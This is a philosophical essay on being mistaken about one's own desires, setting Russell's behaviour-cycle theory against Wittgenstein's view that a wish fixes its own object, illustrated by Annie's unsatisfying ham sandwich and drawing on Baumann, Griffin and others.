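# Mistaken desire: when what an agent thinks it wants is not what satisfies it

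## What it means to be wrong about what one wants

Desire here means wanting in the ordinary sense, whether for a drink of water or for a sick friend's recovery. People usually assume that they know their own desires directly, in a way that they don't know anyone else's. Yet they sometimes get exactly what they asked for and find that it doesn't satisfy them. It is unclear whether they were then wrong about the desire itself or only about something closely related to it. The answer depends on what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another.

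The following example is adapted from one in the philosopher Peter Baumann's paper *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020). Annie is restless at her desk late in the morning. She finds the thought of a ham sandwich pleasant and tells a colleague that she wants one. She buys a sandwich and eats it. It is good, just like the one she had pictured, but when she returns to her desk she is as restless as before.

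According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone who wants a cup of tea will typically make one, or feel the urge to. She will also like the thought of tea, dislike being without it, keep thinking about it, and see it as a good idea. Annie was in this condition about the ham sandwich, so by the ordinary signs she did want it, but she got no relief. Describing her situation properly takes three words that everyday English uses more or less interchangeably.

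*Fulfilment* means that the desired state of affairs comes about. Annie wanted to eat a ham sandwich and ate one, so her desire was fulfilled, whatever her mood afterwards. *Satisfaction* means that the person's unrest ends in relief or pleasure, whether or not she got what she said she wanted. *Cessation* means only that the desire stops, for any reason. Baumann distinguishes the same three things and warns that philosophers do not agree on how to use the words.

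At an ordinary lunch, fulfilment, satisfaction and the end of the desire come together. But suppose the shop has run out of ham, Annie settles for cheese, and her restlessness goes away. Her desire is satisfied but not fulfilled, and according to Baumann the cheese may even do her more good than the ham would have. If bad news on the way to the shop makes her forget about food, her desire ceases, though she has eaten nothing and feels no relief. A desire can also cease when someone gives up on it, as when Baumann imagines resigning himself to a day without spaghetti carbonara and the wish fades. Fulfilment can also come alone. Annie wants her brother's train to have arrived on time. It did, an hour ago, but he has not rung, so she goes on wanting and worrying.

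Relief while the desire continues is harder to judge. Baumann rules out this combination by treating satisfaction as a special case of cessation. But suppose Annie is content after her cheese sandwich and still hopes to try that shop's ham later in the week. It seems natural to say that she has kept the desire and lost the unrest. Whether that is right depends on whether a desire is itself a state of unrest or something that unrest often accompanies.

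### Four different mistakes

People who come home disappointed tend to say "I suppose I didn't really want it". The remark covers at least four different mistakes.

Annie may have misread her present unrest. Suppose she slept badly and mistook her tiredness for hunger. Closing her eyes for twenty minutes would have ended the unrest, but a ham sandwich would not have.

A person can also read the present correctly but mispredict how something will feel. In *Miswanting* (2000), the psychologists Gilbert and Wilson named this error "miswanting". They describe people who can picture the sun and surf of a desert island in fine detail but are still disappointed by the holiday, because they had not realised how much they depend on a daily routine. In *Affective Forecasting* (2005), they report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings.

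An agent can also know what it wants but choose a bad means of getting it. A traveller who wants to reach the city centre quickly may want to take the train because he believes it is the best way, unaware that repairs have closed the line. He is mistaken about the train service, but he does want to reach the city centre.

Finally, pursuing a desire may change what a person wants. Suppose a clerk wants a promotion so that he will have money and free evenings for painting. The years of work it takes to win the promotion make him care about running the office, and he does not miss painting. He may not have made a mistake, since he may have understood perfectly well what he wanted at the time. If he was mistaken, it was in assuming that he would still have the same tastes when he came to judge the result.

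These cases differ in what information would have prevented the trouble. The traveller needed a timetable. The holidaymaker needed a trial weekend on the island, or an honest account from somebody with similar habits. The clerk needed to know about the person he would become. Annie lacked a fact about her own condition at eleven that morning, which is why her case looks most like a mistake about a desire she already had.

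The boundaries are not entirely firm, though. Gilbert and Wilson interpret "I want a doughnut" as, roughly, admitting that one could feel better and guessing that a doughnut will fix that. If every want has that form, then everyone ultimately wants to feel better, and Annie chose a bad means to that end, just as the traveller did. So it matters whether Annie wanted the sandwich for itself or as a way to feel better.

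### Objects, means and preferences

The *object* of a desire, also called its content, is what the desire is for. Most theories take the object to be a state of affairs rather than a thing. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, for example, the object of her desire is that she eat one soon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason for this view is that someone who wants tea would not normally think she had got what she wanted if she owned a cup of it but never drank it, or only drank one ten years later.

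The words we use to describe a desire seldom specify its whole object. In Baumann's example, Mary wants her friends' quarrel to end, but presumably not by her shooting them. Similarly, someone might argue that Annie wanted a ham sandwich *that would settle her*, and that she never got one. Her desire would then be unfulfilled as well as unsatisfied, which makes the case less puzzling. Baumann accepts that some desires include satisfaction in their objects in this way, but denies that all do.

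An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. Most people want pleasure in this way, and many want their children to do well. An *instrumental* desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A single desire can be both. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to thrive for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If Annie wanted the sandwich purely as a cure for restlessness, her desire rested on a false belief, and we would expect her to lose it on learning the truth. If she also wanted it because she likes ham, she got part of what she wanted.

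A preference ranks one thing above another. A *stated preference* is what a person says she prefers when nothing depends on the answer, as when Annie ticks ham over cheese on a canteen questionnaire. A *revealed preference* is the ranking an observer infers from choices whose consequences the chooser bears, such as what Annie buys with her own money week after week. If she ticks ham but buys cheese, the observer has to decide how much weight to give each. Even when the two preferences agree, getting what she prefers may not satisfy her. On the morning in question, Annie said she preferred ham and bought it, but it did not satisfy her.

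### Russell's demand

In the first lecture of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argues against the belief that people know their desires immediately, without having to observe what they do. If they did, he says, it would be odd for them to be wrong so often. In his account, a person feels dissatisfied and theorises that a certain thing would remove the feeling, but the theory is frequently false. Russell thought this gap between what people believe they desire and what would really content them was so common that "any theory of desire which fails to account for it must be wrong".

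The demand is not entirely neutral between Russell and his opponents. Russell describes a mismatch between what someone believes they desire and what would in fact bring relief. This mismatch makes the person wrong about their desire only if the object of a desire is whatever would bring relief. Russell holds that view, but his opponents reject it. Annie could have wanted ham, just as she believed, and still been wrong to expect it to help.

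Russell's examples of mistaken desire are of different kinds. In one, a dissatisfied person guesses wrongly what he wants, and is disappointed when he gets it. In another, someone envies an acquaintance and behaves maliciously towards him without noticing that envy is the motive. In a later lecture, Russell adds people who say they are pursuing one end while their actions tend towards another, such as those who hurt people they hate, believing that punishment will reform them. The historian of philosophy Nicholas Griffin (2015) argues in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that psychoanalysis influenced the theory more than behaviourism did, which would help to explain why hidden motives are so prominent in it. But a theory could explain one of these kinds of mistake well and the other badly.

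To account for such errors, a theory of desire must at least allow that they can happen. A theory on which a person's sincere word settles what she desires does not, because it implies that Annie cannot be wrong. Few theories need to go that far. Someone who holds that the object of a desire is whatever would fulfil it can still accept that people are poor judges of their own desires because, as Baumann notes, that view of the object does not seem to imply anything in particular about self-knowledge.

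On a stricter reading, we must explain why people are wrong about what they want, and why they are wrong so often. Russell's explanation is that people discover their own motives as they discover other people's, by watching what they do and inferring a desire that would prompt it. The belief that motives are normally conscious makes mistakes more likely. A person whose friends accuse her of a shameful motive tries to remember ever saying to herself "I wish that would happen", finds that she never did, and concludes that they are being unjust. Psychologists can investigate the claims in an explanation like this, unlike the bare admission that error is possible.

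One can also accept every fact about Annie's disappointment and say that she knew quite well what she wanted, but was wrong about her tiredness or about what a sandwich can do for it. Almost anyone would explain the case of the traveller and the closed railway line this way. Those who say it of Annie must still explain why people in her position so readily declare that it was not what they wanted. If they reject this explanation, they have to show how "I want a ham sandwich" could have been false when she had all the usual signs of wanting one.

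The main theories of what fixes the object of a desire have different implications for Annie's sentence. Russell held that the object is whatever would end the restless activity, so Annie wanted a rest without knowing it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher who is the best-known critic of this view, held that a desire specifies its own object in advance, so she wanted the ham sandwich whether or not it did her any good. On the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Those who rely on revealed preference judge what she wanted by what she chose when she had to live with the result. Reward-based theorists explain desire in terms of what an agent finds, or expects to find, rewarding; the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for instance,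 identifies desiring a state of affairs with using representations of it to drive a form of unconscious learning. Those who appeal to a better-informed self ask what Annie would want if she knew more, including how badly she had slept.

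## Russell's view: the desired thing is whatever ends the unrest

It sounds strange to say that Annie wanted a rest when all she had in mind was a ham sandwich. Russell thought this was because most people have the order of events backwards. In the third lecture of *The Analysis of Mind*, he describes what he takes to be the common-sense view of desire. On this view, Annie first imagines eating a sandwich and has a special feeling of wanting towards what she imagines. This desire causes both her discomfort at not having the sandwich and her trip to the shop. The view makes desire much like belief, since someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects it both have rain in mind and differ only in their attitudes.

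Russell had held something close to this himself. He says that until very recently he had agreed with the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano that nearly all mental states are by nature directed at objects. He collects facts that make the common-sense view look more and more awkward, until it seems easier to drop it and begin with the discomfort. He doesn't claim that logic can refute the view.

### The hungry animal

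Russell's main example is a hungry animal, such as a dog. The dog is restless and goes to the places where it has often found food, sniffing and looking about. Once it is close enough to smell or see something edible, it hurries over and eats. Then its whole manner changes, and it may lie down and sleep.

*Discomfort* sets the dog moving. For Russell, this is a property of a sensation or other mental occurrence that stimulates movements tending to produce a change that ends the occurrence. The feeling in the dog's empty stomach is uncomfortable in this sense because it starts a search that tends to end in a full stomach. Russell distinguishes discomfort from pain, quoting the neurologist Henry Head's observation that tickling the sole of the foot can cause discomfort without being painful. Discomfort may also have a distinctive felt quality, but Russell sees no way to decide whether it does,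 so he defines it by its effects, which he thinks nobody can deny.

The search and the meal make up a *behaviour-cycle*, a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. If a loud bang sends the dog running for cover, fear has started a new cycle before the first was complete.

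The *purpose* of a cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. For the dog, the purpose is eating enough food, and the nap is only the quiet that follows. The dog *desires* the purpose as long as the cycle continues. By this definition, it wants food from the moment it starts looking, whether or not it ever thinks of food.

*Pleasure* is the counterpart of discomfort. A sensation is pleasant if it stimulates no movement, or only movement that tends to prolong it, as when the dog that has eaten stays where it is.

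Finally, a desire is *conscious* when it comes with a true belief about its purpose. A man with an empty stomach who believes that lunch will settle him has a conscious desire for lunch. If he has no idea what would settle him, or the wrong idea, his desire is unconscious. Feeling sure does not make a desire conscious. Annie was sure about the sandwich, but if sleep would have quieted her instead, she had an unconscious desire for sleep.

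These definitions allow a desire to be vague or specific. Russell says that hunger requires only food in general, while the sight of a particular piece of food can start a desire that only eating that piece will end. In both cases the object is whatever would bring the cycle to rest. Baumann says that, for Russell, a desire's content consists in its "satisfaction conditions". If a desire is identified correctly on Russell's account, fulfilment and satisfaction always occur together, as they did not when Annie ate her sandwich.

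Russell thinks an animal can act without foreseeing the result, so a thought of the meal need not be what moved the dog. A bird that mates, builds a nest, lays eggs, sits on them and feeds the young for the first time can hardly foresee how the process will end. It must have an impulse to each act as the moment for it comes. Desire in its primitive form is therefore "a push, not a pull". A person who reflects may learn what will bring relief, so that discomfort calls up the thought of its remedy, but the discomfort is still what moves the person to act.

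Russell admits that it isn't always clear what counts as a behaviour-cycle. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a hollow it can't flow out of, and we could loosely say that it wants to get there. We don't say so because physics explains the movement of water, and Russell accepts that we might stop attributing desires to animals too if we knew enough chemistry. An animal that falls off a cliff also struggles until it reaches the ground and is then still. Russell excludes this case because the fall is plainly mechanical, and because animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. He would presumably say something similar about Wittgenstein's best-known objection, that on Russell's view, if a punch in the stomach took away someone's appetite for an apple, the punch would be what they had wanted.

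The definitions of discomfort and pleasure owe a good deal to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how animals learn. But as *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) points out, Thorndike's own definitions do not refer to "mental occurrences". Russell added the inner states. He acknowledges that he briefly leaves the behaviourist's position when he presumes that hungry animals feel discomfort, and Griffin concludes that the theory is only partly behaviourist. The addition helps with Annie's case, because an observer would see little at her desk, but she does have a feeling, and something would end it.

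### Animals, and people who deny what they are doing

Russell has two main reasons for preferring this account, and the first comes from animals. We can tell more or less what an animal wants by watching it. Since watching shows us only what the animal does, desire must be something that can show in action. Russell then takes what he calls "an easy step" to the view that, in an animal, desire simply is a certain pattern in what it does. Griffin finds the same argument in notes Russell wrote in prison in 1918, where Russell gives simplicity as his reason for taking the step.

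The step from recognising desire by behaviour to identifying desire with behaviour is harder to justify than Russell suggests. A doctor can recognise measles by the rash, but measles is not a rash. Russell's best support for the step is that we can predict what the dog will do without referring to its supposed thoughts. We see that it has behaved in the hungry way for the last minute and expect it to go on doing so for the next.

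Russell then has to extend the account to people. In his second lecture he argues that there is probably no wide mental gap anywhere between single-celled creatures and human beings. This continuity alone doesn't settle whether we should explain animals by what we know of ourselves or ourselves by what we observe in animals. Russell mostly favours the second, because animal behaviour is simpler and we are less inclined to assume that we already understand something unfamiliar. He calls this preference a matter of degree, since people know things about themselves that no observer could see directly.

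Russell's second reason comes from psychoanalysis, the method of Sigmund Freud and his followers, which traces a patient's symptoms to wishes that the patient doesn't acknowledge. In the general pattern Russell describes, a person says that he wants A and that he is acting to get it. An observer sees that his actions are likely to produce something quite different, B, which is the kind of thing people often pursue but don't like to admit to. The person may also hold false beliefs that make his actions look like a means to A.

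Russell gives the example of people who punish those they hate. Because they believe that punishment reforms the wicked, they can act on an impulse to hurt while thinking that they want to bring sinners to repentance. As evidence, Russell says that the criminal law has always been harsher than it would have been if a wish to improve criminals had really inspired it. This is suggestive, but harsh laws could also exist because legislators want to deter crime, or because they honestly overestimate how much good a long sentence does.

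Russell thinks the self-deception most people would attribute to the punisher is usually a myth, because deceiving oneself requires knowing the truth and hiding it. He says most people have never discovered their vindictive impulses, just as they have never discovered the exponential theorem, so they have had no need to hide either from themselves.

Both psychoanalysis and the First World War made Russell suspicious of the motives people claim to have. In his autobiography, which Griffin quotes, he recalls that the war gave him a view of human passions similar to that of psychoanalysis before he had studied it. He had supposed that most people liked money better than almost anything else, but he discovered that they liked destruction even better.

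Najjar (1987–88), in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, argues that these facts count against the common-sense view only if it holds that every desire is conscious, and he sees little reason to think it does. Ordinary people readily accept that someone can wander about not knowing what he wants, or act without knowing why. The view Russell attacks seems to Najjar to be partly a straw man, and closer to the view of Alexius Meinong, Brentano's successor, than to common sense.

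A defender of common sense can say that the punisher has an imagined end, the suffering of his enemy, but doesn't acknowledge it. Russell allows that this is plausible in many cases, but thinks it becomes less so the further psychoanalysts go from anything resembling a conscious wish. It is hard to believe that a person has been picturing and concealing an end he could barely have put into words. A tendency to remain restless until a certain thing happens doesn't require picturing anything. Russell's account is simpler here, although the evidence from animals and patients doesn't force anyone to adopt it. Najjar suspects that Russell's deeper motive was philosophical. Russell had come to believe that mind and matter are both built out of the same neutral material. This doctrine, neutral monism, ruled out mental states that are by nature directed at objects.

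### How people come to be wrong

Russell reads Freud as saying that an unconscious wish was once conscious, and that the person then repressed it out of disapproval. Russell agrees that repression happens but denies that this is how wishes usually come to be unconscious. In his view, all wishes start out unconscious, so we need to explain how people ever learn what they want.

On Russell's view, a person learns what he wants from experience, in the same way that he learns what other people want. Russell therefore expects mistakes to be more common where people have less experience. Few people are wrong about hunger, because everyone has often been hungry and eaten, but people with little or no experience of sex are often wrong about erotic desire. Civilised life makes mistakes more common because it requires people to hold back many of their impulses. They never find out where those impulses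 would have led, and may quickly forget having had them.

People also mistake their own desires out of laziness. Observing oneself takes effort, so most people instead assume they have whatever wishes the current theory of human nature would lead them to expect. Russell remarks that people used to find themselves full of virtuous wishes and since Freud have found themselves full of wicked ones, and he thinks that in most cases they reached these conclusions without observing themselves.

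By this reasoning, Annie's mistake should be fairly unusual. She has been tired and hungry thousands of times and knows what helps with each. If she was wrong, it was probably because the two feelings were hard to tell apart that day and it was nearly time for lunch. Russell's claim that people are constantly mistaken about their desires seems more plausible for wishes they seldom get to test, such as fame or a different career. It would take experiments to find out how often people misread a want as simple as Annie's.

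### Desires that begin as mistakes

Russell observes that believing one wants a thing, even mistakenly, often produces a real desire for it. This is partly because words affect people's emotions, as they do in rhetoric, and partly because believing that one wants something one doesn't have is normally uncomfortable in itself, and discomfort starts a behaviour-cycle. He calls the result a secondary desire.

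Russell's example is a man whose vanity is wounded when a woman jilts him. His natural impulse is revenge, like that of the scorned lover in a John Donne poem who plans to haunt the woman as a ghost. But the man is too vain to admit how badly she has hurt him, and he thinks of himself as too humane for anything so crude. He feels a restlessness that at first seems to have no aim, and eventually decides that he wants to change his profession or go round the world.

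This is wrong as an account of his original unrest. But now that he has decided he wants to travel, he does want to, strongly enough that he may set off. Russell expects the mistake to show in two ways. When the man is sleepy, drunk or delirious, he will say things meant to injure the woman. He will also find the East less fascinating than he had hoped, unless he hears that somebody has jilted her too. If he does, he will believe that he feels sincere sympathy for her, and will suddenly take much more delight in tropical islands and Chinese art.

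Russell made the story up, so it proves nothing, but it illustrates what evidence for a hidden desire would look like. A disappointing voyage would not be enough, because the man might only have misjudged how much he would enjoy travelling. The drunken remarks and the pleasure at her bad luck suggest that he wanted revenge.

Getting the object of a secondary desire ends that desire's own discomfort, but the original unrest remains. Russell thinks this is why people come to believe in the vanity of human wishes. In his words, "the vain wishes are those that are secondary", and people's mistaken beliefs keep them from recognising which those are. He thinks fulfilling a primary desire can still bring thorough satisfaction.

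This also gives him a better answer about Annie than saying only that she wanted a rest and not a sandwich. Her restlessness at eleven o'clock was a desire for rest. Once she had told herself and a colleague that she wanted ham, she may well have acquired a second desire, for ham, which would explain why she had all the usual signs of wanting a sandwich. "I want a ham sandwich" was false about the restlessness she was trying to explain, but it became true of the second desire. Eating the sandwich satisfied only that second desire.

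A desire to believe something is a special case. People may want to be universally admired, or want the universe to end in happiness for everyone. They can't bring these things about, but they can get much of the satisfaction by believing that they are true or will be. Russell is willing to call this self-deception, because the person does have a motive for the false belief. But as with other secondary desires, some of the original discomfort remains.

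### An ordinary false belief

If Russell is right, a mistaken desire is an ordinary mistake, like being wrong about which switch works the hall light. Annie had a false belief about what would end her restlessness, and she could have corrected it by trying a nap. We need not suppose that one part of her knew the truth and hid it from another. The same account covers the dog, which has no beliefs about its desires that we need to consider, and the punisher, whose beliefs are wrong.

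Russell's theory fits less well when the agent can do nothing to bring about what she wants. Annie wants her brother's train to have arrived on time, but nothing she does tends towards that result. According to Griffin, Russell wrote in his prison notes that "impractical wishes", which suggest no activity, seem a problem for behaviourism. Critics have also complained that the theory is circular and that it applies only to needs. *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* (1986) rejects both complaints, arguing that the critics ignored Russell's neutral monism.

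The larger problem is that people lose any special authority about what they want. Russell doesn't deny that they know some things about themselves better than anyone else does, such as when they have a toothache, what they dreamed and what they are thinking about. Annie knows that she is restless, and she has usually seen more of her own past behaviour than her colleagues have, but that only gives her more evidence. Her sincere statement that she wants a sandwich is a hypothesis about a cause, and a colleague who has watched her yawn all morning may have a better hypothesis.

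The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that Russell reached this position by confusing two uses of introspection. As Najjar reports the objection, looking inward to find out what sort of state wanting is differs from looking inward to find out what one wants. Najjar replies that Broad considered only the preliminary remarks in the first lecture and overlooked the developed theory in the third. Even so, the distinction matters, because introspection might be useless for discovering what desires are made of and still be a good way for someone to find out that she wants tea.

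## Wittgenstein's view: a desire specifies its own object

Suppose Annie asks a colleague to bring her a ham sandwich, and he brings her a pillow instead because she has been yawning all morning and he thinks a nap would do her more good. He may be right, and she may thank him, but he hasn't brought what she asked for. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about orders in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone told to fetch a yellow flower can't justify his choice by saying that this flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction, because the order was for a yellow flower, not for one that gave him that feeling.

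Wittgenstein thought that a wish settles in advance what would fulfil it, just as an order settles what would count as obeying it and a statement settles what would make it true. Nobody has to check the weather to find out what "It is raining in Leeds" means, or what would fulfil a wish for rain in Leeds. Later events decide whether the wish comes true, but they can't change what it was for. If Annie wishes for a ham sandwich, eating one fulfils her wish, and her restlessness that afternoon can't show that she had wished for something else.

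On Wittgenstein's view, Baumann writes, the relation between a desire and its object is internal or logical. If something else would fulfil the wish, it would be a different wish. On Russell's view the relation is external, and we have to find out by experience that food quiets a hungry dog.

In *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, the philosopher Tim Crane traces the idea that a desire specifies its own object to a rule in Wittgenstein's earlier notes: the wish that something should happen is the wish that would be fulfilled by its happening. If Annie wishes to eat a sandwich, we use the same words to say what she wishes for and to describe the event that would fulfil her wish. The rule is meant to remove a puzzle about how her wish can be about a sandwich she hasn't yet eaten and may never eat. On Wittgenstein's account, only the way we use the words has to connect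 the wish with what would fulfil it.

Crane thinks this is too simple. He imagines expecting the postman to bring his mail, without knowing that the local parson has taken a second job as a postman. When the parson turns up with a mailbag, Crane is astonished, yet his expectation has come true. So the wording of an expectation doesn't reveal everything about what fulfils it. This doesn't help Russell, because whether the delivery fulfils the expectation depends on whether the parson really is the postman, not on whether anyone feels calmer afterwards. But it does show that Wittgenstein's view allows one kind of mistake, in which a person gets what she wanted and fails to recognise it.

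The rule also leaves open the larger question of what it is about Annie that makes her wish a wish for ham. If we already know that she has this wish, we can use the rule to say what would fulfil it. Wittgenstein has given only a test that any answer to the larger question must pass.

Russell's account fails in an ordinary case, which Baumann quotes from the *Blue Book*, a set of notes that Wittgenstein dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. Someone says "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me." If the object of a wish is whatever ends the unrest, the speaker must have wished for the pear, and the sentence makes no sense. But people do say such things, and we understand them. Wittgenstein concludes that the tension of wishing can go away while the wish is unfulfilled, and can remain after the wish is fulfilled.

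Wittgenstein also rejects Russell's view that statements about what one wants are hypotheses about what would bring relief. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he writes that saying one would like an apple does not mean one believes an apple will quell a feeling of dissatisfaction. Annie may well believe this about her sandwich, but that belief is separate from her desire, and she could want the sandwich even if the belief were false.

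### The punch and the coal-cellar

Griffin finds in the *Philosophical Remarks* Wittgenstein's most famous objection to the view that the object of a desire is whatever ends it. A man wants to eat an apple, but somebody punches him in the stomach and he loses his appetite. On this view, he had wanted the punch all along. According to Baumann, Wittgenstein was already criticising views of this kind in his early notebooks, before Russell defended one.

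Russell had once used much the same argument against the philosopher William James. James had proposed that his idea of his dog counts as knowledge of the dog if it can lead him, through further experiences, to seeing and hearing the dog. In *Theory of Knowledge*, which he wrote in 1913, Russell replied with an example in which he wants to be with his dog and sets off for the next street, hoping to find him there. On the way he falls into a coal-cellar, and the dog has fallen into it too. His idea has led him to the dog, but nobody would say that he knew where the dog was.

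Griffin concludes that James has to distinguish the results a person intends from those that merely happen. To do that, James would need a theory of desire, and it is hard to see how he could build one purely from causes and effects. Griffin then changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else, but the fall still ends Russell's search. By the 1921 theory, it seems that what Russell really wanted was to fall into a coal-cellar.

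Griffin's best guess is that Russell didn't notice the problem because he thought his definitions already covered such cases. The movements need only *tend* to cause a certain result, and accidents and new cycles count as interruptions. Looking for an apple doesn't usually end in a punch, and a punch seems clearly to be an accident. Russell hadn't simply moved on to a different subject, since his prison notes of 1918 discuss knowledge and desire together.

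### Replies on Russell's behalf

Griffin first tries defining the purpose of a cycle as the result in which cycles of that kind usually end. A punch in the stomach usually ends a search for apples, but few such searches end that way, so the definition doesn't make the punch their purpose.

To find out how searches for apples usually end, however, we first have to identify some. This is a severe form of what philosophers of probability call the reference-class problem. The chance of finding an apple depends on which searches we count, such as those in autumn or those in a famine, and there is no agreed way to choose. Normally we can at least start with the class of searches for apples. Russell can't, because on his theory behaviour is a search for an apple only if behaviour of that kind tends to end in getting one. He would have to know the tendency before he could pick out the class he needs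 to work it out.

He might do better with movements we can recognise without knowing what they are for. Dogs turn in circles before lying down, which flattens the grass. But they also do it indoors, where it tends to damage the carpet, and Griffin doesn't believe his dog is trying to damage the carpet. Human behaviour is even harder to classify by how it looks. People brush their teeth to keep them healthy, and also in the hope of finding a sexual partner.

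Even if we could sort behaviour into the right classes, the revised definition would face Griffin's example of a police force whose searches usually end with the criminal getting away. By that definition, the force wants criminals to get away. Some police forces may want that, but others are just bad at their job. Similarly, people have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, but no selection of their attempts will show a tendency to produce one.

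A defender of Russell could say that the police keep looking after an escape but would stop after an arrest. That seems right, and it gives a sensible answer about perpetual motion too. But it identifies the object of a desire by what *would* end the search rather than what usually ends it, and a punch would also end the search for an apple. Going back to what usually ends a search excludes the punch, but it makes failure the goal whenever such searches usually fail.

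The remaining exception is for accidents, which Russell defines as the intervention of purely physical laws that cause mechanical movements. But physical laws are at work in everything an animal does, including walking to its food. When a bottle slips from Griffin's fingers and smashes, we call it an accident because we know he wanted a drink. If he had wanted to smash the bottle, his grip would have loosened and it would have fallen in the same way. Russell's reasons for excluding the animal that falls off a cliff don't help much either. The animal's fall is mechanical, but so is a bungee jumper's, and she jumped on purpose. Russell also says that animals don't repeat a fall, but Griffin replies that a stunned one may get up and fall over several more times, while a mountaineer who wanted to be the first to climb a peak can never do it again.

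Psychoanalytic evidence, which Russell relied on, makes this worse for him. Psychoanalysts describe many apparent accidents that they believe served a hidden purpose. An analyst who thought Russell's fall was no accident would be more likely to suspect that he wanted to get out of an appointment that afternoon than that he wanted to be in a coal-cellar. But the fall made Russell miss everything he had planned for the day, and we cannot tell from behaviour-cycles which appointment he was avoiding.

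The last exception, for cycles interrupted by other cycles, causes the most trouble. Griffin cites the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thought that it made Russell's definition "wholly unusable". In Griffin's example, a person goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple instead. Her movements up to the moment she reached the bowl would have been the same if she had wanted an apple from the start. We can say that an apple-seeking cycle interrupted a banana-seeking one only if we already know what she was after, but Russell's definition was supposed to use the cycles to identify what she was after.

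Russell could say that she just wanted some fruit, since he allows desires to be vague. In many such cases that will be true. But somebody who wanted any fruit and somebody who wanted a banana differ in what they want, even if both walk over and eat an apple.

Kenny went further and argued that the definition leads to an infinite regress. To identify one cycle, we would have to identify the cycle that interrupts it, and so on. Griffin thinks this is too strong, because we need to know only where the second cycle begins. A period of quiet won't mark that point, since animals rest in the middle of a hunt and busy creatures go straight from one pursuit to the next. Discomfort might, since Russell believed it starts each cycle. But in the fruit bowl case, there would have to be one sort of discomfort for bananas and a noticeably different sort for apples, and Griffin finds this incredible. The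 suggestion also fits badly with Russell's claim that people often misread their discomfort.

### What can be repaired

Baumann is more hopeful that a Russellian can repair Russell's account to deal with the punch itself. He thinks Russell confused the end of a desire with its satisfaction. On the repaired account, a desire is satisfied only if the organism feels relief or pleasure as a result of its own behaviour, and its discomfort prompted that behaviour. This rules out a stranger's punch, a drug secretly put in your coffee to cheer you up, and a falling branch that happens to scratch your itching elbow. Some reward theorists offer a different repair, based on reinforcement.

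Baumann's repair depends on saying what counts as someone's own behaviour. He discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which Abe is out climbing with Kay and wants to kill Kay. The thought makes Abe so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope, and Kay falls to his death. Abe's desire caused the death he wanted, but he didn't let go on purpose. Excluding this case requires distinguishing what Abe does from what merely happens to his hand, which is the same problem the dropped bottle raised.

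The pear example seems to me a worse problem than the punch example, because it meets all of Baumann's conditions. The person felt hungry, went looking for fruit, ate a pear and felt better as a result, but she had wished for an apple. Baumann accepts that no adjustment to the causes will solve this, because Russell has left out the internal relation between a desire and its object.

Desires can also differ when behaviour does not. Two people may behave identically on their way to a play, though one is going for the staging and the other for the writing. Annie may want a ham sandwich from the shop next door without wanting one of the cheapest sandwiches there, even if ham is the cheapest. Desires with such specific objects also help explain how people reason. Annie wants a ham sandwich and believes that the shop sells them, so she decides to go there. Baumann doesn't see how Russell could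 explain this step if her desire were only a restless state that food tends to end.

### What becomes of Annie's mistake

On Wittgenstein's view, Annie wanted a ham sandwich and got one. Her mistake was to believe that it would settle her.

Wittgenstein does recognise another use of "wish", in which people say they don't know what they wish for. Annie might have said this at eleven o'clock, before she thought of lunch, when she was restless and nothing in particular had occurred to her. When she settled on ham, she formed a wish for ham.

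This is close to what Russell would say about her secondary desire for ham. He and Wittgenstein could agree that she was restless, that she came to want ham, that ham didn't help and that sleep would have. They disagree about whether the restlessness was already a desire for sleep. Russell says it was, because sleep would have ended it. Wittgenstein holds that a feeling isn't a wish for something just because that thing would end it.

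For ordinary disappointments, Wittgenstein's view is a fair answer to Russell's demand that a theory of desire account for people's mistakes. It is consistent with all the facts, and Russell's explanations of why people go wrong still apply. People with little experience of fame will be bad at guessing what fame would do for them, whether we call this ignorance of their desires or ignorance of fame. But if Annie says afterwards that a sandwich wasn't what she wanted, we can't take her quite literally. She must mean that it wasn't what she needed, or that what she wanted most was to feel better.

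The answer works less well for Russell's punisher, who believes that he wants to reform the wicked when he really wants to hurt them. He is wrong about what he wants, not about the effects of getting it. The idea that a desire specifies its own object allows for this mistake. But the case conflicts with Wittgenstein's further claim that anyone who has learned to talk knows what he longs for before he gets it, since the punisher can talk.

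Baumann observes that Wittgenstein's remarks on self-knowledge don't all support the same view. Without this further claim, the punisher can be wrong about what he wants. But we still need some way to tell that he wants his enemy to suffer, and the obvious evidence is what he does.

### Wanting something and expecting it to satisfy

If wanting a sandwich and finding relief in it are separate, it is a little strange that Annie was so surprised when the relief didn't come. Baumann thinks Russell noticed a real connection between the two that Wittgenstein missed.

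Wittgenstein asks us to imagine someone saying "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" The remark makes sense if the speaker is hungry enough to eat three apples, or if she wants a steak and has been offered only fruit. But if she means that the apple won't satisfy her in any way, the remark sounds absurd. It resembles G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." Both halves could be true, yet it is hard to see how anyone could sensibly assert them together.

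Baumann concludes that a person's beliefs connect desire with satisfaction. Wanting an apple doesn't guarantee that an apple will satisfy, so Wittgenstein is right about the desire itself. But a rational person who believes she wants an apple will also believe that having one would satisfy her to some degree. People learn from experience what satisfies them, as Russell said, and come to want things partly on that basis.

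This explains Annie's surprise and why she might say afterwards that she hadn't really wanted the sandwich. Now that she knows it doesn't help, she no longer wants one, and it is easy to assume she didn't want one that morning either.

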